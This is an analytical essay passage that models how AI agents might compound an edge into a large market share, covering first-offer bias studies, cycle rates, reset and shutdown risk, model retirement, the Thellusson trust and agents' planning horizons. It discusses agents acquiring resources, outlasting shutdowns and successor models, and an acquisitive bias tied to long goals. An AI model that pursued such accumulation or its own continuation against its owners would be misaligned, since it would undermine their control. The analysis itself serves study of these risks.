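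Bansal and colleagues found that when three identical businesses appeared in a list of search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash chose each about equally often. The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Across all the models, agents accepted the first offer 60–100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time.

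Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that respond first. In their mildest case, which falls below that range, GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5. Even this could matter a lot. Suppose three equal sellers would each earn 5% of their capital per cycle if they split the customers evenly. If the fastest wins 60% of the business and the other two share the rest, it earns 9% and they earn 3% each, which gives it an edge of 5.8% per cycle. The edge is the same however small the fastest seller's lead in response time.

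Bansal and colleagues conclude that agents take the first acceptable offer instead of comparing several, and that businesses would have more reason to speed up their replies than to improve what they sell. They note that their market is static, so nobody learns from earlier purchases. A real customer who kept overpaying might tell the agent to wait for three offers. Taking the first offer costs the customer little when the offers are alike, and a seller with a fast agent can keep its advantage only until rivals reply just as fast.

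*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between hotels, presenting every choice in both orders. Five models, all small, chose the first hotel 88–100% of the time. The other 23 responded to the hotels' features, though many leaned slightly towards one position. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested two small models from the GPT-5.4 family on pairs of software tools with identical listings, and the first tool's share was about 72 percentage points higher than the second's. In an exploratory test, Claude favoured the second tool.

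Kireyev found that the same two GPT-5.4 models paid attention to price and quality. The results are consistent if the models pick by position mainly when nothing else separates the options. A quick reply would then be most valuable where sellers offer nearly the same thing. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how much extra a seller can charge by adding marketing cues, also found a strong bias towards the first option among AI shopping agents, so the bias has persisted.

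These experiments vary the order of a list, so the agent does not have to decide whether to wait for another offer. *PrefBench* (2026) tests something closer to that decision, although its agents were sellers. Three models negotiated 7,500 times each with buyers whose willingness to pay was hidden. DeepSeek V4 Flash finished in the first round 7,408 times, Kimi K2.6 every time and Qwen3.6 Plus 7,489 times. They reached a deal in more than 99% of cases but earned far less profit than a simple rule that lowered its price gradually. A buyer that settled as quickly would produce the first-offer effect.

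Other negotiations run too long. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, supply-chain agents took about three rounds to close a deal, whereas an ideal negotiator would have needed 1 to 1.5. They captured about 95% of the available surplus before the paper discounted the value of later rounds, but only about 66% after. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that final prices between leading models still depended heavily on the opening proposal, so moving first can affect the price as well as who gets the deal.

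A market can remove the reward for replying first by collecting all the offers before anyone chooses, as Budish and colleagues propose for stock exchanges. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models as sellers in a sealed-bid market. The best at winning customers, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, were often not the most profitable, and even the strongest earned less than a third of the profit that was possible with hindsight. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated classic market experiments with AI agents in place of people. Prices moved towards their efficient level more slowly than they had with people, or not at all, so fast trading among agents doesn't guarantee good prices.

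### Three activities compared

In online trading, the number of worthwhile trades limits an agent's cycles well before its thinking time does. The median Swedish high-frequency firm bought and sold the equivalent of its largest position about 2.8 times a day, or roughly 700 times a year. If it could keep up that pace day and night in a market that never closed, it would complete about 3,000 cycles a year. A trader who restakes once per trading day completes 250 a year.

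An agent that sells software work can write code in minutes, but must then wait for the customer to accept it and pay. Monthly invoices allow 12 cycles a year, and daily acceptance with fast payment allows about 250. Selling small services to other agents for instant payment could be faster still if there were enough buyers. Physical retail is usually slower. The bicycle shop described earlier completes six cycles a year, and a shop that sells its stock every week completes about 50.

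The table below uses the same net edge of 0.1% per cycle for all three activities. This favours the fast activities, because a retailer that earns 2% per round has more room for a large edge than a trader that earns a few thousandths of a percent. With an edge of 1% per cycle, the retail times would be about a tenth as long. The shortest times also assume that the edge lasts at that pace and that opportunities grow with the agent's capital.

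| Activity | Limiting step | Plausible cycles a year (*f*) | Time to go from 0.01% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online trading | Supply of profitable trades, then settlement and market hours | 250–3,000 | 3–37 years |
| Software services | Customer's acceptance and payment | 12–250 | 37–770 years |
| Physical retail | Delivery and sale of stock | 6–50 | 180–1,500 years |

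## How long compounding lasts before it is interrupted

The times in the last table, from three years to about 1,500, assume that the agent keeps compounding throughout. If its horizon *H* is shorter than that, the useful question is how large its share will be when it stops. By then it has completed *f* × *H* cycles, so

odds at the horizon = starting odds × (1 + *e*) to the power *f* × *H*

and the share follows from the odds as before.

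An agent that starts with 0.01% of a market and has an edge of 0.1% per cycle holds 0.014% after a year of daily cycles, or 39% after a year of hourly cycles. With hourly cycles, it would hold only 0.8% if compounding stopped after six months, and 98% if it continued for 18 months.

For a small edge, the log growth in the odds is almost exactly *e* × *f* × *H*, so halving any one of the three cancels doubling another. With hourly cycles, an agent with an edge of 0.2% reaches a 39% share in six months, while an agent with an edge of 0.1% takes a year. The next table gives the results for a starting share of 0.01%.

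| *e* × *f* × *H* | Growth in the odds | Share at the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 0.03% |
| 3 | 20-fold | 0.2% |
| 5 | 148-fold | 1.5% |
| 7 | 1,100-fold | 10% |
| 9 | 8,100-fold | 45% |
| 11 | 60,000-fold | 86% |

An interruption halfway through the horizon reduces the final share by far more than half. An agent on course for a 50% share at the end has only 1% at the midpoint.

### Resets at random

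Many interruptions have no fixed date. An agent might lose its capital to fraud or a software fault, or a regulator might close its market. If each cycle has a chance *h* of a reset, the chance of lasting *N* cycles is (1 − *h*) to the power *N*. At an edge of 1%, the agent needs 926 cycles to go from 0.01% to half the market. Its chance of lasting that long is about 40% if *h* is 0.1%, and about 0.01% if *h* is 1%.

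A smaller edge takes more cycles to compound, and each cycle is another chance of a reset, so the chance of success depends on the ratio of *h* to *e*. The chance of reaching half the market without a reset is roughly the starting odds raised to the power *h* ÷ *e*. For an agent that starts with 0.01% of the market, this is 40% when *h* is a tenth of *e*, 1% when it is half of *e*, and 0.01% when the two are equal.

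Faster cycles help against a risk that builds up over time, but not against one that comes with every cycle, such as the chance that a customer's payment is fraudulent. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the owner shuts the agent down. With an edge of 0.1%, an agent on hourly cycles needs 384 days to reach half the market and has about a 90% chance of lasting that long. On daily cycles, it needs 25 years and has a 7% chance.

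Resources can become concentrated even when each agent is unlikely to survive. If 10,000 agents each grow 1% faster per cycle than their rivals, but have a 1% chance per cycle of losing everything, on average only about one is left after 926 cycles. Any survivor has 10,000 times its original stake, relative to its rivals. On the same measure, the group's expected total holdings have hardly changed, but any that remain usually belong to one or two agents.

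On average, the group's holdings grow relative to its rivals' by a factor of (1 + *e*)(1 − *h*) per cycle, or about 1 + *e* − *h*. If *e* exceeds *h*, the group gains share even though almost every member fails. With an edge of 2% and a reset chance of 1%, a group that starts with 0.01% of the market should reach half of it in about 944 cycles. Only one member in 13,000 lasts that long without a reset, so the group has to be large.

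If the owners restart failed agents with fresh stakes, the group settles into a stable pattern as long as *e* is below *h*. How unequal that pattern is again depends on the ratio between *e* and *h*.

| Edge as a fraction of the reset chance | Share of the group's holdings that the top 1% of agents have in the long run |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 63% |
| 100% or more | Keeps rising towards 100% |

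An owner of many copies of an agent can avoid depending on a lucky survivor by pooling their holdings after each cycle. Resets then remove a fraction *h* of the pool's capital per cycle, which leaves a net edge of about *e* − *h*. With an edge of 0.1% and a reset chance of 0.05%, the pool needs about 18,400 cycles to go from 0.01% to half the market. A single agent with the same edge and reset chance would have a 1% chance of ever reaching half. As with bets, pooling fails if the copies are all reset at once, as they would be after a ban on the model they share.

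### Death, heirs and the Thellusson will

The commonest reset for a human fortune is the owner's death, after which heirs divide or spend what is left. Peter Thellusson, a merchant banker, tried to prevent this. According to Seymour and Haggerty (2010), in *Slavery Connections of Brodsworth Hall (1600-c.1830)*, he came to London from Geneva in 1760, reportedly with £12,000, and made his money from banking, trade and loans to Caribbean plantations worked by slaves. When he died in 1797, his family put his wealth at nearly £1 million, though £700,000 is probably nearer the truth. Growing from £12,000 to £700,000 in 37 years takes about 11.6% a year, after everything he spent. (This ignores the capital he had from his family's bank.)

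Thellusson left fairly small legacies to his wife and six children. According to the Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010), about £600,000 went to trustees, who were to invest all the income in more land until all his sons had died, along with any grandsons and grandsons' children who were born or conceived before his death. This covered nine people, including unborn twins. After they had all died, the eldest male descendant of each son would take a third of the estate. Nobody alive when Thellusson died could inherit any of it.

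Compound interest alarmed people. The lowest estimate in the report of the first court case is that the fund would grow to more than £19 million after 70 years at 5%. This is correct, because 5% a year for 70 years multiplies a fund by about 30. The family sued within nine months, but the Lord Chancellor, Lord Loughborough, upheld the will in 1799, and the House of Lords confirmed the decision in 1805.

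Loughborough disliked the will and had meanwhile taken a bill to Parliament to stop anyone from copying it. The Accumulations Act 1800 limited how long income could accumulate, but not the rate of return. Income could accumulate for only one of four periods: the life of the person making the arrangement, 21 years after that person's death, the childhood of people alive or conceived at the death, or the childhood of those who would be entitled to the income as adults. At 5% a year, a fund grows to 2.8 times its size in 21 years, so a second Thellusson could have turned £600,000 into about £1.7 million.

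The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own will, and his trust ran for 59 years, until the last of the nine died in 1856. At 5% it would have grown to more than £10 million. In 1859 the estate was worth little more than half a million pounds, so it had not grown.

Legal costs account for part of the difference. The Scottish Law Commission cites estimates of more than 950 court orders and £150,000 in legal costs over about 60 years. Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, has a higher figure for a shorter period. In an 1833 debate on a bill to rescue the estate, Sir Robert Peel put legal and management costs up to then at £178,827, or about £5,000 a year. One member recalled that an actuary had expected the estate to reach nearly £3.7 million by 1825, before expenses. Another said the family had directed the land purchases to suit themselves, and much of the spending had gone to the people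 with the greatest interest in the estate.

These costs cannot be the whole explanation. The £600,000 estate initially earned nearly £20,000 a year, or 3.3%, so 5% was too optimistic. With £5,000 a year taken off, the return would have been 2.5%, which would still have produced about £2.6 million over 59 years. Whatever happened to the rest of the money, the trust had almost no net growth, and so no edge, despite its very long horizon. Thellusson earned his 11.6% by running a business, and he could not pass that skill on to his trustees.

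Some of the legal limits have since weakened. The Scottish Law Commission concluded that the reasons behind the 1800 Act no longer held, although it saw some merit in the objection that the dead should not restrict the living. South Africa has no rule against accumulation. An AI trustee that worked cheaply and indefinitely might avoid much of the leakage that ruined Thellusson's plan. This is one way AI could remove shocks, as Trammell and Patel expect it to.

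### What stops an agent

Most AI agents stop compounding much sooner than a person does, because their job ends. An agent hired to buy a used bicycle, for example, has a horizon of one purchase. On Anthropic's platform for running agents, each session starts fresh by default, and whatever the agent built up disappears when the session ends, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. The money stays in the owner's account, and the owner decides whether to stake it again.

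Even partial payouts can stop an agent's share from growing. An agent with an edge of 0.1% per cycle and 250 cycles a year outgrows its rivals by 28% a year. If its owner takes out 22% of the balance each year while the rivals' owners take nothing, its share stays about the same.

Budgets also limit how long compounding lasts. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes the instructions for an AI agent that ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. They included the line "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0" and a rule against ordering much more stock than the vending machine and its store could hold. Bankruptcy would reset the agent's growth, and the stock rule caps it. A shop that can't hold more than about 30 of each product has little use for extra capital, however well it trades. If an owner lets an agent manage up to ten times its starting stake, an agent with an edge of 1% over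 rivals whose resources don't grow reaches the cap after about 231 cycles and then stops gaining share.

Model retirement is an interruption specific to AI. Companies withdraw old models partly because keeping them available is costly and complex, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Once a model is retired, any request to it fails. The table combines dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's schedule. It counts time from the date in each model's name, which is usually close to its release.

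| Model | Date in its name | Retirement | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | January 2027 | 15 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 months |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 months |

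Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for most generally available models, but may withdraw a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice. Some customers can keep an OpenAI model longer by paying for dedicated capacity, and people who run an openly published model on their own computers face no retirement date.

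Retiring a model does not empty the account its agent was managing. If it did, the agent's horizon would be one to two and a half years. That would be too short for slow businesses to gain a large share, since even an agent with a 1% edge and daily cycles needs 2.5 years to go from 0.01% to half its market. An agent with a 0.1% edge and hourly cycles needs just over a year, so the limit would barely restrain it.

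### What passes to the next model

Anthropic's office shop stayed open when the model running it was replaced. In the first phase of the experiment, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic then moved it to Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. The shop mostly stopped having loss-making weeks and spread to New York and London. Anthropic also gave the agent better tools and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, so the new models may not account for all of the improvement. Anthropic retired Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, after the shop had moved to newer models, so the retirement did not interrupt the business.

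The money passes easily to a successor, but the knowledge may not. Some of it is in files. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories that developers can export and several agents can share, but a successor still has to make sense of them. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) advises developers to treat an upgrade as a migration, test the new model on the old memories and rebuild the index it uses to search them. It also distinguishes the points at which information can be lost. If a supplier always delivers late, for example, the old model may never have written this down, or the new one may fail to find the note or misread it.

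A bad change of model can slow compounding. An agent with 250 cycles a year and an edge of 0.1% adds 0.25 of log growth a year. If each change leads to mistakes that lose a tenth of its capital, log growth falls by 0.105, so a yearly change would cancel about two fifths of the gain. The loss would be a much smaller share of the gain for an agent with 3,000 cycles a year. A better successor might also win the loss back, though rivals will be upgrading too.

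Whether an agent has survived a change of model depends partly on how the agent is defined. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines an agent as its identity, memory and code, and allows the underlying model to change. It also proposes rules for who may authorise a successor. Under this definition, an agent could have a horizon of decades while running on dozens of models.

An AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet could pay without asking anybody, but it would still depend on people to keep it running. Some developers of these wallets say that a wallet lets an agent earn, spend and survive on its own. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls this a misconception, because the operator can still shut down the model or the servers.

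A legal entity would last longer. In the AI-run company that Arbel and colleagues propose, the company owns the assets, including the computing power, and a digital certificate determines which AI systems may act for it. Ordinary companies already outlive their founders, but this one could routinely outlive its entire staff, keeping its property as individual AI copies were started and shut down. Humans would still own the company and could presumably take profits out or close it, and a court could order it to pay damages.

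### How far ahead an agent plans

An agent's *planning horizon* is how far ahead it counts outcomes when it makes a choice. This differs from *H*, which is how long its gains keep compounding, and from METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can finish.

A longer planning horizon can create an edge. Suppose an agent can spend 5% of its capital on a forecasting tool that adds 0.1% to its growth in every later cycle. The tool pays for itself after about 51 cycles, so an agent that looks 20 cycles ahead declines it and one that looks 1,000 cycles ahead buys it. After 1,000 cycles, the buyer has 2.6 times as much as the agent that declined. The two agents may have the same goals, but the buyer acquires more because it takes later growth into account.

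Arbel and colleagues state their resource constraint thesis in terms of long-term goals for a similar reason. An agent that has to book a flight by Friday has no use for more money than the ticket costs, but one that has to keep a laboratory going for 50 years can always use more. Longer tasks could therefore strengthen an acquisitive bias and give it more time to work.

The risk of a reset should weaken the bias. With a 1% chance of shutdown in each cycle, an agent lasts about 100 cycles on average, so it has little reason to sacrifice anything now for gains that arrive after several hundred. This reasoning fails if the agent cares about what happens after it stops. Thellusson planned for a time when he and all his children would be dead, and an agent that expected its successor to pursue the same goals might plan the same way.

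Far-sightedness can also come from instructions. Thellusson's will ordered his trustees to reinvest, so they did not have to be patient themselves. Short-term targets set by an owner have the opposite effect. In the later phase of Anthropic's shop experiment, a second AI agent acted as the shopkeeper's boss and pursued a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter. Anthropic reports that this boss agent cut discounts by about 80% but tripled the number of refunds, and approved about eight times as many requests for leniency towards customers as it refused. Sales counted towards the target even if they left no profit to reinvest.

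Nobody seems to have measured how far ahead AI agents look when they choose between spending and reinvesting. A simple test would be to offer agents investments like the forecasting tool, with different payback times, and see whether they accept more of them when the task is longer or when a successor will take over the account.

### An estimate with all the inputs

The following three settings are illustrations, not forecasts, and all start with 0.01% of a market. In the cautious case, a service business bills monthly and its gains last about as long as one model does. In the other two, the account passes from model to model for ten years. The cycle rates fall within the earlier ranges for software services and online trading.

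| | Cautious | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net edge per cycle (*e*) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Cycles a year (*f*) | 12 | 250 | 3,000 |
| Horizon (*H*) | 2 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Chance of a reset each year | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of reaching the horizon without a reset | 64% | 35% | 60% |
| Yearly growth relative to rivals | 0.12% | 28% | 20-fold |
| Share at the horizon, without a reset | 0.01% | 0.12% | Nearly 100% |
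| Time needed to reach 50% | 7,700 years | 37 years | 3 years |

The yearly growth row is a useful check on the others. In the middle case, the agent beats its rivals by 28% a year for ten years, which would be an outstanding record for any business, and still ends up with only about an eighth of a percent of the market.

The fast case requires the agent to outgrow its rivals 20-fold every year until it owns most of the market. Whether this is conceivable depends on the market's size. If the market contains $10 million, the agent starts with $1,000, and a small trader with a good method might grow that fast for a while. If the market is all the world's capital, the agent starts with $50 billion, and no known line of business could absorb that much money and still grow at that rate. High-frequency traders run out of profitable trades with far less capital.

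The middle case is the most sensitive to errors in the inputs. If the edge, the cycle rate or the horizon is twice as large as assumed, the final share is about 1.5% instead of 0.12%. If two of them are, it is about 69%. Unlike doubling the edge or the cycle rate, doubling the horizon also doubles the time the agent is exposed to resets, which lowers its chance of avoiding one from 35% to 12%.
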